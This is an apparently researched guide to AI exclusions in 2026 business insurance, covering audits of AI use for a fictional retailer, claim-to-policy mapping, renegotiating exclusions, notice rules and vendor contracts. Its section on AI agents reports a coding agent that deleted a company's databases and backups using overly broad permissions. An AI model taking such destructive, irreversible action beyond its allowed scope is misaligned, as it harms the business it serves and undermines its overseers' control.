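| Jones Day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lowenstein Sandler | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Haynes Boone | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pillsbury | Only statements in applications | Yes | Mentions it | Yes | No |
| Buchalter | Only before adopting AI | No | Mentions it, with a warning | No | No |
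| Honigman | No | No | For the vendor | No | Yes |

The split probably reflects how law firms divide their work. Lawyers who handle insurance disputes wrote about policies, while Honigman addressed technology lawyers and the commercial teams that negotiate software deals. On 30 July, Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* (2026), an alert from another law firm, advised businesses to review vendor contracts and insurance together.

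Four of the five firms wrote their April advice before The Information reported on 23 April that states had approved most requests for AI exclusions. Buchalter wrote five days after the report but mentioned only that insurers had sought approval, so the advice was not a reaction to the news of the approvals.

All five firms sell advice to policyholders, and some of the steps they recommend would bring them work. Haynes Boone's alert offers its own insurance recovery group's help, and Lowenstein Sandler suggests hiring coverage lawyers when buying a policy. This commercial interest may help explain what the firms emphasize, but it doesn't make their advice wrong. A business can do most of an audit with its own staff.

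### Listing each use of AI

Other firms gave fuller instructions. Shumaker advises businesses to start by listing every use of AI, including approved tools, customer-facing systems and AI features inside software bought for another purpose. It also advises them to list "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without permission.

AI inside purchased software is easy to miss because the business may never have decided to buy AI. A company might have licensed a payroll program in 2022 and received an AI assistant with an update in 2026. Its purchasing records would not show the AI, so someone has to go through the existing software contracts and ask each supplier whether its product includes AI.

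Companies can look for shadow AI in expense claims, which may show subscriptions, and in network records, which may show visits to public chatbots. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an insurer's guide for British customers, recommends logging the use of AI tools where feasible and keeping a list of permitted ones. Staff will probably be more candid about what they use if the company doesn't threaten to punish them for it.

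Rosanes (2026), in *Why AI risk management starts with a written policy*, quotes Tim Davis, an executive at the insurance broker POWERS, who would begin with a written policy stating which AI tools employees may use. Davis says that without one, a company's exposure to AI is "almost impossible to identify". That seems too strong, since a company without a policy can still ask its staff what they use. A lawsuit will concern what employees did, which a policy doesn't record. But a policy does give employees a reason to report mistakes, and many companies don't have one. Gallagher's 2026 survey, which Rosanes cites, found that fewer than half of organisations had a formal framework for managing AI risk.

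For each use, the business should record who uses the tool and for what purpose, as Lowenstein Sandler advises, along with the vendor's name. It should also record whether the use is incidental or central to the business, a distinction Jones Day draws. The distinction helps at renewal, when the business may ask the insurer to keep covering incidental uses. But it is a poor guide to risk, because a tool that helps one employee write warning labels for ladders might be incidental to the business and still lead to its worst claim.

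It is also useful to record whether the tool can generate text, images or other content, since ISO's exclusions apply only to generative AI. The date the business began using it can help show whether AI played any part in an older injury.

A list of AI uses goes out of date quickly. *Old policies for new technology*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, advises businesses to include planned uses and update the list as they adopt new tools. A sensible minimum is to update it before each renewal and whenever a major supplier adds AI to its software.

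### Matching likely claims to policies

Next, the business considers what could go wrong with each use and who would sue. Shumaker points out that a chatbot creates different risks from a coding assistant or a hiring tool. The business then works out which of its policies would pay for such a claim.

Chubb's guide shows what the result might look like. It matches 20 AI incidents to the policies most likely to cover them and notes the probable points of dispute. For example, if AI software in a finance department pays the wrong person, the insurer may question whether it was fraud or a mistake, because many crime policies do not cover pure error. Chubb, which had itself filed to use AI exclusions in the United States, also suggests that customers have their broker explain how each policy would respond to at least three AI incidents and which would pay first.

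The table below does the same for Tansley Home, the invented retailer, and its five claims. Suppose that its audit found the following.

| Use of AI | Source and role | Likely claim | Check first | Check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website chatbot | Vendor's service; central | Wrong safety advice injures a customer | CGL, Coverage A | Umbrella |
| Writing headlines | Public tool, unapproved; incidental | An advertisement copies a rival's slogan | CGL, Coverage B | E&O |
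| Scoring applicants | Part of purchased HR software; central | A rejected applicant alleges discrimination | EPLI | D&O |
| Drafting cleaning rotas | Assistant in office software; incidental | A shopper slips on a wet floor | CGL, Coverage A | Umbrella |
| Forecasting demand | Tansley's own system; central | Shareholders allege exaggeration | D&O | Cyber |

The chatbot needs more than one line in the audit because it could also misstate the returns policy, reveal one customer's address to another or accuse a competitor of fraud, and the resulting claims would fall under different insurance policies. Chubb and Honigman disagree about cover for the first of these errors. Chubb expects a technology E&O or professional liability policy to cover the claim when wrong instructions from an AI system cost a customer money, though it warns of disputes over what counts as a professional service. Honigman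 argues that technology E&O policies are for companies that supply technology, and that a business using a vendor's tool to serve its own customers probably isn't covered.

Honigman's view seems more persuasive for a furniture shop. Tansley could settle the question before renewal by asking its E&O insurer, in writing, whether answering customers' questions is an insured service. If it isn't, Tansley has no cover for such a claim with or without an AI exclusion, and negotiating over one would be wasted effort.

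In the copied slogan case, the type of policy that pays affects how much is left for a settlement. Haynes Boone's *What Every Lawyer Should Know About Insurance Coverage for Intellectual Property Risk* (2026) explains that a CGL insurer typically pays defence costs in addition to the policy's limit. If Tansley spends $300,000 defending the case, a CGL policy with a $1 million limit still has the full $1 million for a settlement, while an E&O policy of the same size that counts legal fees against its limit has only $700,000. An E&O policy therefore does not fully replace the advertising cover that Tansley loses under CG 40 47.

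Tansley's human resources department might leave the scoring tool off the list because it thinks only the vendor uses AI. The applicant will still sue Tansley, which made the hiring decision. Chubb's guide puts discrimination by hiring software under EPLI first and D&O second, in case someone accuses managers of failing to oversee the software.

The cleaning rota would probably not appear on the list, because nobody at head office knows that a shop manager drafts rotas with AI. Recording every such document would be impractical, so a company would do better to list the AI office assistant once and note what managers commonly use it for. This leaves the audit weakest for everyday accidents such as this one.

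The danger lies in what Tansley told investors about the forecasting system, and a list of software would include only the system itself. Chubb advises companies to audit their public statements about AI as well as their use of it. For Tansley, those statements would include annual reports, presentations to analysts and advertisements.

After matching the claims, the business has to read the policies. Fenwick recommends reading the definitions, exclusions and endorsements together with the insurer's basic promise to pay. A term may limit cover for AI-related losses without mentioning AI. Jones Day's 2024 commentary warned that exclusions for cyber incidents or electronic data in D&O policies could have this effect. Shumaker expects some insurers to argue that an injury was not an "occurrence", roughly an accident, because the business deployed the AI intentionally. That argument looks weak,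 because insurers don't treat every van collision as intentional just because the company chose to put vans on the road.

### Why the same mistake can fall under different policies

The policy that applies to a claim depends on how the claimant frames it, not on the AI tool involved, which Fenwick calls "classification risk." A business therefore can't simply assign each tool to one policy, such as the chatbot to cyber and the forecasting system to E&O.

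Suppose a Tansley employee pastes customers' records into a public chatbot to sort a mailing list, and the records leak. If customers sue over their loss of privacy, that is a cyber claim. If the records came from a hotel chain that hired Tansley to furnish its rooms, the chain might say that Tansley did its job badly, which sounds like an E&O claim. Shareholders might accuse the directors of failing to supervise the use of AI, which would be a D&O claim. Tansley might need three policies to cover this one mistake, so an audit should list several possible claimants for each important use.

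An AI exclusion qualifies Fenwick's point. The pleading still determines which policy might pay, but whether the exclusion applies depends on the technology. Shumaker notes that businesses think about insurance in terms of the harm, while insurers may increasingly ask whether AI contributed to it. For every claim on its list, Tansley has to ask what the harm is and whether AI contributed to it. For example, an AI exclusion may prevent a cyber policy from paying for a privacy lawsuit it would otherwise cover.

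Insurers can be reluctant to answer such questions in public. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published a report describing four losses: a payment fraud using deepfakes, a data breach, a faulty AI output that harms someone else, and an outage at a major AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the report says these losses involve different policies but doesn't say which policy pays for each. Hinton regards this restraint as the real finding, but it may be ordinary caution, since the answer depends on each policy's wording and a customer could quote the report in a dispute. Chubb published its answers but labelled them "indicative only".

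### AI agents and the word "user"

Cyber policies need a closer reading if the business uses AI agents, because agents can cause a loss without breaking into a system. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that these policies often pay only after an event such as a "security failure" or "unauthorized access", and that the definitions of these events vary.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's working databases and their backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. The agent had used a digital key that gave it too many permissions, and nobody had attacked the company.

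Whether a policy covers such a loss can depend on who counts as a user. Suppose a policy covers damage by an "authorised user" who exceeds their permissions. If "user" means only a human being, the insurer can say that no user did anything wrong. If the word includes software, the policyholder has a good argument for cover, as long as the agent exceeded its permissions. But the same reading could bring the agent within an exclusion for harm by insiders. Reed Smith's *Navigating cyber risk* advises policyholders to negotiate exceptions to insider exclusions for a related reason, which is that employees or other approved users often carry out data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data an AI system learns from.

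Before renewal, a business can ask its cyber insurer whether the policy counts an AI agent as a user, and whether the answer is the same in the promise to pay and in the exclusions. Morgan Lewis recommends checking whether coverage requires an outside attacker, bad intent or stolen credentials.

Even a favourable definition won't cover every mistake. If Tansley's purchasing agent acts within its authority but orders 40,000 wardrobes instead of 400, the company has made a bad purchase, but no data or network has been damaged. Morgan Lewis thinks such a loss may look more like an operational or professional mistake than a cyber event. An executive at a Verisk underwriting business told Rooprai and Saini in August that some insurers might also classify it as non-cyber.

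Businesses are more likely to be covered when an agent causes a familiar kind of cyber loss. Rooprai and Saini found that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. One of them, QBE, said that it still covered losses from a conventional cyber incident if AI had led to it. For each agent, the audit should therefore record which systems it can enter, what it may do there and which actions need a person's approval. Morgan Lewis advises keeping logs of the agent's instructions and decisions, because after a loss the business may have to show whether the agent exceeded its authority.

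### The Geneva Association's chart

A business looking for a ready-made version of this exercise might find one in the chart of 14 AI risks and eight policies that CSIS reproduced. The chart comes from an October 2025 report by the Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry. The risks range from bodily injury and discrimination to market manipulation and autonomous weapons. The policies include the main liability policies and some that many businesses don't buy, such as intellectual property insurance.

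CSIS counted 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but the chart labels them "excluded, unless customised contingent liability added", so an insurer might agree to cover some of them for a customer who asked. Some of the exclusions also result from the chart's layout. The row for loss of financial assets notes that this requires a crime policy, but the chart has no column for crime policies.

The Geneva Association adapted the chart from a fact sheet that Aon published in 2023, so the chart cannot show how much cover the 2026 exclusions removed. It also doesn't describe Tansley's own policies, but Tansley could borrow the layout, replace the columns with the policies it holds and fill in the answers from their wording.

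The same report's survey of businesses in six countries gives a good reason to do this. More than 60 per cent of medium-to-large firms believed that their insurance already covered risks from generative AI. Many may have been right at the time because of silent AI cover, but a firm that still believed it in 2026 without checking its renewal could easily have been wrong.

### What underwriters asked

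Insurance application forms are the most immediate reason for businesses to list their AI uses. Much of what lawyers wrote about insurers' questions was prediction. Lowenstein Sandler told businesses to expect "increasingly granular questions" about how far their business models depend on AI. Shumaker wrote that underwriters might increasingly ask about approved uses, testing, human review, access controls and vendor oversight.

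There is also some evidence that insurers had begun asking about AI use. Beazley made its questions about AI governance a condition of cover. Ropes & Gray reports that some insurers had introduced endorsements requiring policyholders to disclose their AI use and how they govern it. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy. He said insurance colleagues were considering whether a company had a policy on AI use, how it controlled access to data and whether it trained staff about misuse. By 16 April the subject was common enough for a BARBRI course for lawyers, *Insurance Exclusions for AI Liabilities* (2026), to cover what insurers were requesting in applications for AI cover. None of these sources shows how many ordinary renewal forms asked about AI.

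Chubb's guide suggests that businesses ask their own questions, including which controls the underwriter expects against deepfake fraud, such as calling back to confirm a payment, and whether these will be warranties. A warranty is a promise that the policyholder must keep for the cover to apply. If a company promises to confirm every large payment by telephone and an employee skips one call, the insurer may have grounds to refuse the claim.

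### Rescission and the risk of keeping a record

A wrong answer on an application can cost a business more than an AI exclusion. An insurer that relied on a misstatement when it issued a policy may be able to rescind the policy, or cancel it from the beginning. It then returns the premium and pays no claims, even those unrelated to the misstatement. In most states the misstatement must be material, meaning roughly that a true answer would have changed the price or the decision to insure. Some states also require intent to deceive, and some policies limit the insurer's right to rescind.

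Suppose the application for Tansley's EPLI policy asks whether the company uses AI in hiring. The human resources director says no, unaware of the scoring tool in the vendor's software. During the year, a rejected applicant's claim costs $500,000 and an unrelated harassment claim costs $300,000. With an AI exclusion, Tansley would pay the $500,000 and the insurer would pay for the harassment claim. If the insurer rescinded the policy over the wrong answer, Tansley would get back its premium of, say, $60,000 and have to pay the whole $800,000.

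Lowenstein Sandler recommends an inventory because it lets a business answer its insurer's questions accurately. It also helps to show that an answer was honest when the business gave it. If the list from May includes no hiring tool and the vendor added one in August, the answer in May was true. But if an endorsement makes disclosure a continuing condition of cover, the business may have to tell its insurer about the August update.

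An audit takes staff time, and it also creates a document that the insurer can use against the policyholder. After the shopper slips on the wet floor, the CGL insurer may ask for Tansley's records, and policies normally require the policyholder to cooperate. If the inventory lists shop managers' use of AI to draft cleaning rotas, the insurer could turn to CG 40 47 much sooner than if it had to learn this by interviewing the manager.

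The shopper's lawyers may be able to obtain the document too. Tansley would be in a worse position if the chatbot's safety advice led to an injury and the inventory showed that an employee had noticed the problem months earlier. A lawyer can often keep the legal analysis in an audit confidential, but the underlying facts are not secret just because a lawyer collected them. It is therefore sensible to keep a plain list of uses separate from any opinion about whether a policy covers them, and to fix the problems the audit finds.

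These risks are a weak reason not to have a list, though they do justify writing it carefully. The manager who used AI to draft the rota can be questioned about it under oath whether or not head office recorded that use. A business also doesn't have to give its insurer the whole inventory at renewal. US applicants must generally answer an insurer's questions truthfully, but they have only a limited duty to volunteer information. British law is stricter and requires businesses to make a "fair presentation" of the risk, which matters to anyone following Chubb's guide or insuring in London.

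Tansley has a public chatbot and software that scores applicants, so the protection against rescission is probably worth the exposure. A small shop that uses AI only to tidy its emails, and whose insurer doesn't ask about AI, has less to gain from a detailed audit. It could list its tools on one page and spend the rest of the time reading its renewal papers.

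## Negotiating the exclusion at renewal

A business can ask its insurer to change an AI exclusion before accepting the renewal offer. Once the new policy starts, the insurer has little reason to agree. Tansley Home, the fictional retailer, knows from its audit which claims it should worry about most, so it can judge each possible change by which of those claims would be covered again.

### What to ask for

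Getting the exclusion deleted helps a business most, because it puts the business back where it was under silent AI cover. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026), Jones Day and Lowenstein Sandler all advise asking for this first. Pillsbury's Policyholder Pulse suggests that businesses work with their brokers to find policies without the exclusion, which may mean changing insurer.

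If the insurer refuses, the business can ask for a narrower exclusion, as Jones Day advises in general terms. ISO already has a narrower version for CGL policies, CG 40 48. None of these firms mentions asking for it in place of CG 40 47, but for a shop it may be the second most useful request, after deletion. Tansley would regain its cover for the chatbot injury and the wet floor, and only the copied slogan would remain excluded.

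Jones Day would remove both "in any way involving" and "arising out of" from the exclusion's lead-in phrase. Haynes Boone proposes replacing the whole phrase with "for", so that the exclusion applies only to claims for the alleged negligent use of AI. Lowenstein Sandler gives an example in which loose wording lets an insurer refuse to pay a claim over a firm's professional services because the firm once used AI to write marketing materials.

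Jones Day also recommends negotiating clear definitions of "AI", "generative AI" and "use". "Use" is easy to overlook, but it could cover an employee asking a chatbot a question, a supplier's software running a model in the background, or a manager relying on a report that someone else wrote with AI.

Carve-backs come last because each one restores cover only for the claims it names. Jones Day lists carve-backs for incidental use, negligence, vicarious liability (responsibility for harm done by others, such as employees), bodily injury, property damage and security failures. Shumaker suggests others for ordinary business operations, AI used "merely as a tool", privacy claims, defence costs and losses that AI only partly caused.

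None of the firms suggests removing the words "or alleged", although this would help a business wrongly accused of using AI. An insurer might agree fairly readily, since the exclusion would still apply when AI was at fault.

### A redraft, one change at a time

The wording below is an illustrative version, simplified and slightly broadened, of a clause that Haynes Boone took from an actual policy. Suppose that insurers have put this wording into all of Tansley's policies, and that in the wet floor case the AI tool did leave a gap in the cleaning rota.

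| Change | Illustrative wording | Chatbot injury | Copied slogan | Rejected applicant | Wet floor | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The policy does not cover "any claim in any way involving the actual or alleged use of artificial intelligence" | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Lead-in phrase | "any claim for the actual or alleged use of artificial intelligence" | Excluded | Probably covered | Disputed | Covered | Probably covered |
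| Definition of AI | Adds: "Artificial intelligence means a system that generated the text, images, audio, video or code on which the claim is based" | Excluded | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Definition of use | Adds: "Use means giving that content to anyone outside the business without an employee's approval" | Excluded | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Carve-back | Adds: "This exclusion does not apply to bodily injury" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

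Changing the exclusion's lead-in phrase to "for" preserves the most coverage. The shopper's claim is for a wet floor, and she may never learn that AI was involved. The rival's claim is for copying a slogan, which would be just as unlawful if a person had written the headline. The shareholders' claim is for misleading statements. The insurer could still contest the last two, because no court has yet decided what a claim "for" the use of AI is. The applicant's claim is harder to place because it alleges discrimination by the software.

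The exclusion does not apply to the applicant's case, because its definition of AI covers only text, images, audio, video and code, and the scoring tool produces a number. The definition also refers to what the system actually generated, not what it can generate, so Tansley keeps its cover even if the vendor rebuilds the tool on a large language model, as long as the claim is still about the score.

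Defining "use" makes the cover for the slogan safer, because a marketing assistant approved the headline, but it doesn't restore cover for claims that were clearly excluded. The definition could also cause a new dispute. If the assistant approved 60 headlines in ten minutes, the insurer may argue that this didn't count as approval.

Before the last change, the exclusion applies to AI-generated content that reaches outsiders without an employee's approval. At Tansley, that means the chatbot, the use of AI that an insurer has the most reason to worry about. This wording would be a good result for Tansley, and its CGL insurer would probably refuse the last change.

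### Carve-backs that undo the exclusion

If Tansley obtained carve-backs for both bodily injury and property damage, CG 40 47 would exclude nothing under Coverage A of its CGL policy. An insurer willing to accept that would use CG 40 48 instead.

D&O and E&O policies usually exclude such harm anyway, so the same carve-backs would cost the insurer almost nothing there. The insurer might readily agree to them, but Tansley would gain very little. A business should check what a carve-back would restore in the policy at hand before giving up something else to get it.

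Two other items on Jones Day's list, carve-backs for negligence and for vicarious liability, are too broad for most insurers to accept as they stand. Most E&O claims allege negligence, so a carve-back for it would leave the AI exclusion in an E&O policy with little to exclude. A company's liability for its employees' mistakes is usually vicarious, so a general carve-back for vicarious liability could restore coverage for nearly every claim against it. Tansley might get a narrower vicarious liability carve-back, limited to mistakes by vendors or contractors whose use of AI it didn't know about.

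The effect of a carve-back for security failures also depends on the policy. It would defeat an AI exclusion in a cyber policy, because security failures are much of what such a policy covers. It would change little in most CGL policies, which already exclude data breaches.

Asking the insurer to exempt incidental use of AI is more promising. An insurer that has always covered slips on wet floors has already priced that risk, and an AI-drafted rota hardly changes it. Jones Day does not define "incidental", so Tansley could propose naming the exempt uses, such as drafting internal documents and schedules, instead of leaving the word for a judge to interpret.

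Shumaker's proposal to cover causes other than AI may be the best compromise on the chatbot. If the bookcase was unstable and had no warning label, the insurer could agree to pay for the part of the injury that those faults caused. Tansley would regain some cover, and the insurer would still not pay for harm caused by the chatbot's advice. Dividing responsibility for a broken wrist between two causes would be awkward, though, and the clause should also require the insurer to defend the whole lawsuit in the meantime.

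### Marsh's case against broad exclusions

In October 2026 the broker Marsh argued publicly for narrower treatment of AI. Its chief executive, John Doyle, told investors that the firm was "not trying to poke insurers" but wanted to discuss how AI might change the risks they cover. Nick Studer objected that nobody can separate AI from the other causes of a loss. According to Saini, this objection concerned existing risks in a new form. Studer said other AI risks expose gaps in existing insurance products, which insurers could then adapt. He was open to the possibility of a wholly new kind of risk but not certain that one existed.

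Some insurers share part of this view. Chubb expects many AI incidents to look like familiar claims, such as fraud or negligent advice, and its guide for British customers includes a remark that AI is a "multiplier of existing insured perils". In April 2026, Lerner's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* reported that Kara Higginbotham of the insurer Zurich thought amending policies for AI was unnecessary in most cases. Higginbotham works in professional liability and cyber insurance, so the comment may not apply to CGL policies.

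Insurers reply that a narrow exclusion leaves them covering a risk they haven't priced. Lyons, who expects the exclusions to cause disputes, still calls them a rational response to real uncertainty. Shumaker, which advises policyholders, accepts that AI can multiply a mistake, since a chatbot may give thousands of customers a bad answer that an employee would have emailed to one. The redraft, which limits the exclusion to claims "for" the use of AI, would also give claimants' lawyers more control over what the insurer pays. A lawyer could describe the chatbot case as a claim for an unstable bookcase, and the insurer might have to pay for a loss it thought it had excluded.

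Studer's argument is strong against the wording "in any way involving", because almost any office document now has some AI in its history. But it also counts against narrow exclusions. If nobody can separate AI from the other causes of a loss, nobody can say whether its part was incidental, and a carve-back for incidental use would lead to the same disputes. Insurers do separate causes that act together in other fields, such as wind and flooding in a hurricane, although the disputes can take years.

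To address the concern about multiplying losses, Tansley could offer to accept a cap on the total payout for claims from a single chatbot fault in return for the "for" wording. A cap in one customer's policy would not protect the insurer if the same model failed at thousands of businesses, so the insurer might still want to limit how many customers using that model it insures.

### Size, relationships and information

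According to Haynes Boone, the result of a negotiation depends partly on the policyholder's and its broker's relationships with the underwriter, the policyholder's importance to the insurer's business and how aggressive the requested change is. A chain of 40 shops that pays a large premium may get an hour with an underwriter, but a single shop that pays $3,000 a year for a packaged policy will probably have to accept the exclusion or look for another insurer.

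Switching insurers could still work for much of 2026. In April Lerner quoted John Farley of the broker Gallagher as saying that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the ISO exclusions, and a Marsh executive described the market as restrained. Alana McMullin, the Lathrop GPM partner, told Insurance Journal in July that policyholders might have the most influence over how widely insurers adopted the exclusions, through the policies they chose and their negotiations. An insurer won't withdraw a form because one small shop leaves, but it may listen to a broker with hundreds of such customers.

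A business can also give the underwriter information about how it uses AI. Lerner reported that Westfield Specialty, an insurer, used to ask whether a customer used AI and how. By April it was also asking which models the customer used, how the customer had decided to use them and how it checked that their output was accurate. Tansley can take much of this information from its audit. If Tansley can show that an employee tests the chatbot's safety answers every week, the underwriter has a reason to treat it differently from a retailer that cannot.

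Haynes Boone says that it often "does not hurt to ask", which is good advice, though a refused request may later help the insurer. Suppose Tansley asks for a carve-back for AI-drafted cleaning rotas, the insurer refuses, and a shopper later slips. If a court finds the exclusion ambiguous, the insurer may cite Tansley's emails requesting the change as evidence that both sides thought the exclusion applied to rotas. Tansley could reduce this risk by asking the insurer to confirm that the exclusion does not apply to such uses, and by stating in writing that it seeks only a clarification. Courts usually interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, but some are less willing to do so when the policyholder's own lawyers helped draft it.

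No business appears to have said publicly by early December 2026 that it persuaded an insurer to delete or rewrite an AI exclusion. Haynes Boone says it helps dozens of clients negotiate policy terms every year, but doesn't report how any of them fared on AI. Lawyers base their advice to negotiate on experience with other exclusions. Lowenstein Sandler observes that insurers responded to Covid-19 and cryptocurrency with very broad exclusions and later adjusted them, and Shumaker thinks insurers are most likely to adjust wording while it is new. Both suggest that a business that fails in 2026 should ask again in 2027.

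### Prices in 2026

Businesses can negotiate more easily when insurers are competing for customers, and in 2026 insurers were competing in most lines except US liability. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reported from Marsh's third-quarter index that average commercial rates had fallen for nine quarters in a row and that buyers could generally get better terms and higher limits. Property rates fell 10 per cent. Only casualty insurance, which includes general liability, became more expensive. Its rates rose 1 per cent worldwide because of increases in the United States, where lawsuits and large settlements were pushing up prices.

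US casualty rates had risen much faster a few months earlier, by 9 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, or 12 per cent without workers' compensation, according to Carrier Management (2026). The publication notes that Marsh's index leans towards large customers, so smaller businesses may have seen different changes. In October, *Large property rates fall 14.5%* (Bolivar, 2026) reported that the broker Willis saw increases in excess casualty insurance beginning to peak as new capital arrived.

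CG 40 47 therefore appeared in the part of the market where insurers had the least need to make concessions. Marsh also found that underwriters were looking especially closely at US casualty, D&O and cyber risks linked to AI. But a business that buys several policies from one insurer can negotiate over all of them together. If Tansley's property premium fell from $200,000 to $180,000, it could offer the insurer part of the $20,000 saving to remove the AI exclusion from its CGL policy, or threaten to move both policies to another insurer. Marsh noted that some clients had spent their savings on broader cover or higher limits, while many preferred to keep the money.

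### Filed forms and surplus lines

An underwriter at an admitted insurer may agree with Tansley's redraft but be unable to use it, because the insurer has filed its wording with the state. The underwriter cannot simply replace "arising out of" with "for" in one customer's copy of CG 40 47, but can usually leave an optional endorsement off the policy or use a different one that the insurer has already filed. A small business with an admitted CGL insurer should therefore ask the insurer to remove CG 40 47 or replace it with CG 40 48, rather than pay lawyers to redraft it.

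Larger businesses have more room to negotiate because many states relax the filing rules for big commercial customers. New York, for example, allows specially licensed insurers to cover large or unusual risks without first filing the wording. Fenwick advises policyholders to explore manuscript endorsements, which an insurer writes for one customer. These are more common in D&O and E&O policies than in small firms' CGL policies, so insurers are most likely to accept the redraft above in D&O and E&O policies.

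Surplus lines insurers can usually change their wording freely. *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026) reported in November that the new US head of CFC, a specialist insurer, thought AI and the limits of state regulation were pushing more risk into this market, and said that brokers wanted clear answers on AI cover. Surplus lines insurers' freedom over wording also lets them write exclusions much harsher than ISO's. If one becomes insolvent, its customers usually get no help from the state funds that pay the claims of failed admitted insurers.

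### Excess policies

A concession from one insurer doesn't bind the others. Excess policies commonly follow the terms of the primary policy beneath them, except where their own wording differs. If the excess insurer keeps its AI exclusion, Tansley would be covered for only the first $1 million of the $3 million bookcase award in the earlier example, despite the concession from its CGL insurer.

The simplest remedy is to agree the primary wording early and then ask every excess insurer to follow it without adding an AI endorsement. This takes time because a large company may have a dozen excess insurers, and any of them may refuse. If one did, Tansley could replace it or accept a gap in the middle of its cover. A gap in the higher layers matters less because few claims are large enough to reach it.

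### Notice of reduced cover

Many states require an insurer to warn a business before renewing a policy with less coverage. Notice periods and penalties differ by state, but the rules can give the business time to negotiate and sometimes keep the old terms in force.

New York has one of the stronger rules. For most commercial liability policies, section 3426 of its Insurance Law requires an insurer adding an exclusion at renewal to send notice between 60 and 120 days before the old policy expires. If the notice is late but arrives before the expiry date, the old terms continue until 60 days after the insurer sent it. If the insurer sends no notice by the expiry date, the old terms generally continue for another policy period, usually a year.

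Suppose Tansley's CGL policy is subject to this rule and expires on 1 July 2026. The insurer should send notice of CG 40 47 between 3 March and 2 May. If it sends the notice on 10 June, the old terms last until 9 August, so the exclusion doesn't apply if the bookcase falls on the customer on 20 July, but does if it falls on 20 August.

Section 678.1 of California's Insurance Code sets the same 60-to-120-day notice period for many commercial policies, and late notice likewise extends the old terms until 60 days after the insurer gives it. But the section refers to the "elimination of coverages", and an insurer could argue that an AI exclusion only narrows a coverage that remains in the policy. The policyholder would answer that the exclusion eliminates all coverage for injuries arising from generative AI.

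Florida is one of the states that approved the most AI exclusions. An insurer that changes a policy's terms at renewal there must give the policyholder a separate document headed "Notice of Change in Policy Terms" (Florida Statutes, section 627.43141). If it does not, the original terms stay in force until it gives proper notice at a later renewal or other cover replaces the policy. Once the insurer has given notice, paying the renewal premium counts as accepting the change, so a finance department that pays the invoice automatically could accept an AI exclusion that nobody in the company has read.

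Courts may protect a policyholder even where no statute does. In *Bauman v. Royal Indemnity* (1961), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an insurer that renews a policy without fairly telling the policyholder that cover has been reduced remains bound by the earlier, broader terms. Many other courts have followed a similar principle. An insurer will usually satisfy it by mentioning the AI exclusion prominently in a covering letter, but may not if it adds CG 40 47 to a 150-page renewal document without pointing it out.

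If the insurer gives proper notice, these rules only delay the exclusion. They generally don't help a business that moves to a new insurer, because it isn't renewing a policy, and surplus lines insurers are often exempt. It can also be hard to prove when notice was given. The insurer may say it posted the notice in April, while the business remembers only an email in June. Tansley should keep every renewal document with the date it arrived, including anything the insurer sent only to the broker.

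## Shifting risk to AI vendors by contract

A business that cannot remove an AI exclusion may still be able to recover part of a loss from its AI vendor. Tansley Home buys its chatbot and its hiring software from vendors, and each contract divides the cost of a mistake between buyer and seller. Standard contracts leave most of that cost with the buyer. Some buyers can negotiate better terms, but a vendor's promise to cover losses only helps if the vendor has the money to pay.

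### The terms that decide what a vendor pays

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from specified claims. If the chatbot vendor indemnifies Tansley against injury claims, the vendor pays the injured customer's damages and usually Tansley's legal fees. Tansley generally has to show only that the indemnity covers that type of claim.

A vendor's warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it will work as documented. To recover under a warranty, Tansley has to prove that the vendor broke the promise and that this caused the loss. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects and otherwise provides it "as is". If the documentation warns that the chatbot makes mistakes, an invented safety answer may not breach that warranty. EPIC's *AI Vendor Contracting* (2026) says that a customer who cannot see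 how the AI works or what data it uses has bought a "black box", which would make a breach hard to prove.

A liability cap limits the total that one party can owe the other. A higher cap, which lawyers often call a super-cap, replaces the ordinary one for named losses such as injuries or data breaches. Neither kind of cap creates liability, so if the vendor has promised nothing about injuries and has not been negligent, raising its cap to $1 million does not entitle Tansley to any money.

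Tansley can also ask to become an additional insured on the vendor's policy. The vendor's insurer must then defend and pay Tansley directly, typically for liability connected with the vendor's work, so Tansley could collect even if the vendor were insolvent. The cap in the vendor contract doesn't normally limit what the insurer owes, although some policies pay an additional insured no more than the amount of cover the contract required the vendor to buy. Every exclusion in the vendor's policy applies to Tansley too, and Tansley shares the policy limit with the vendor and perhaps with the vendor's other customers. Tansley needs the endorsement that adds it to the policy, because a certificate of insurance usually records only that a policy exists.

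### What a $60,000 contract recovers

Suppose Tansley pays its chatbot vendor $60,000 a year in monthly instalments, and the customer injured by the bookcase claims $2 million. If the vendor has agreed to indemnify Tansley for injuries, Tansley can recover its loss up to the applicable cap or the amount the vendor can pay, whichever is lower.

| Cap on the injury indemnity | Vendor's means | Most Tansley can recover | Share of the claim | Left with Tansley |
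|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of fees | Ample | $60,000 | 3% | $1,940,000 |
| 12 months of fees, two months into the contract | Ample | $10,000 | 0.5% | $1,990,000 |
| $1 million higher cap | Ample | $1,000,000 | 50% | $1,000,000 |
| $1 million higher cap | $400,000, no insurance for the claim | $400,000 | 20% | $1,600,000 |
| None | $400,000, no insurance for the claim | $400,000 | 20% | $1,600,000 |

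The second row follows from OpenAI's agreement, which caps liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. A new customer has paid very little, so its cap is low. A buyer can avoid this by asking for a cap based on a full year's fees or for a fixed minimum.

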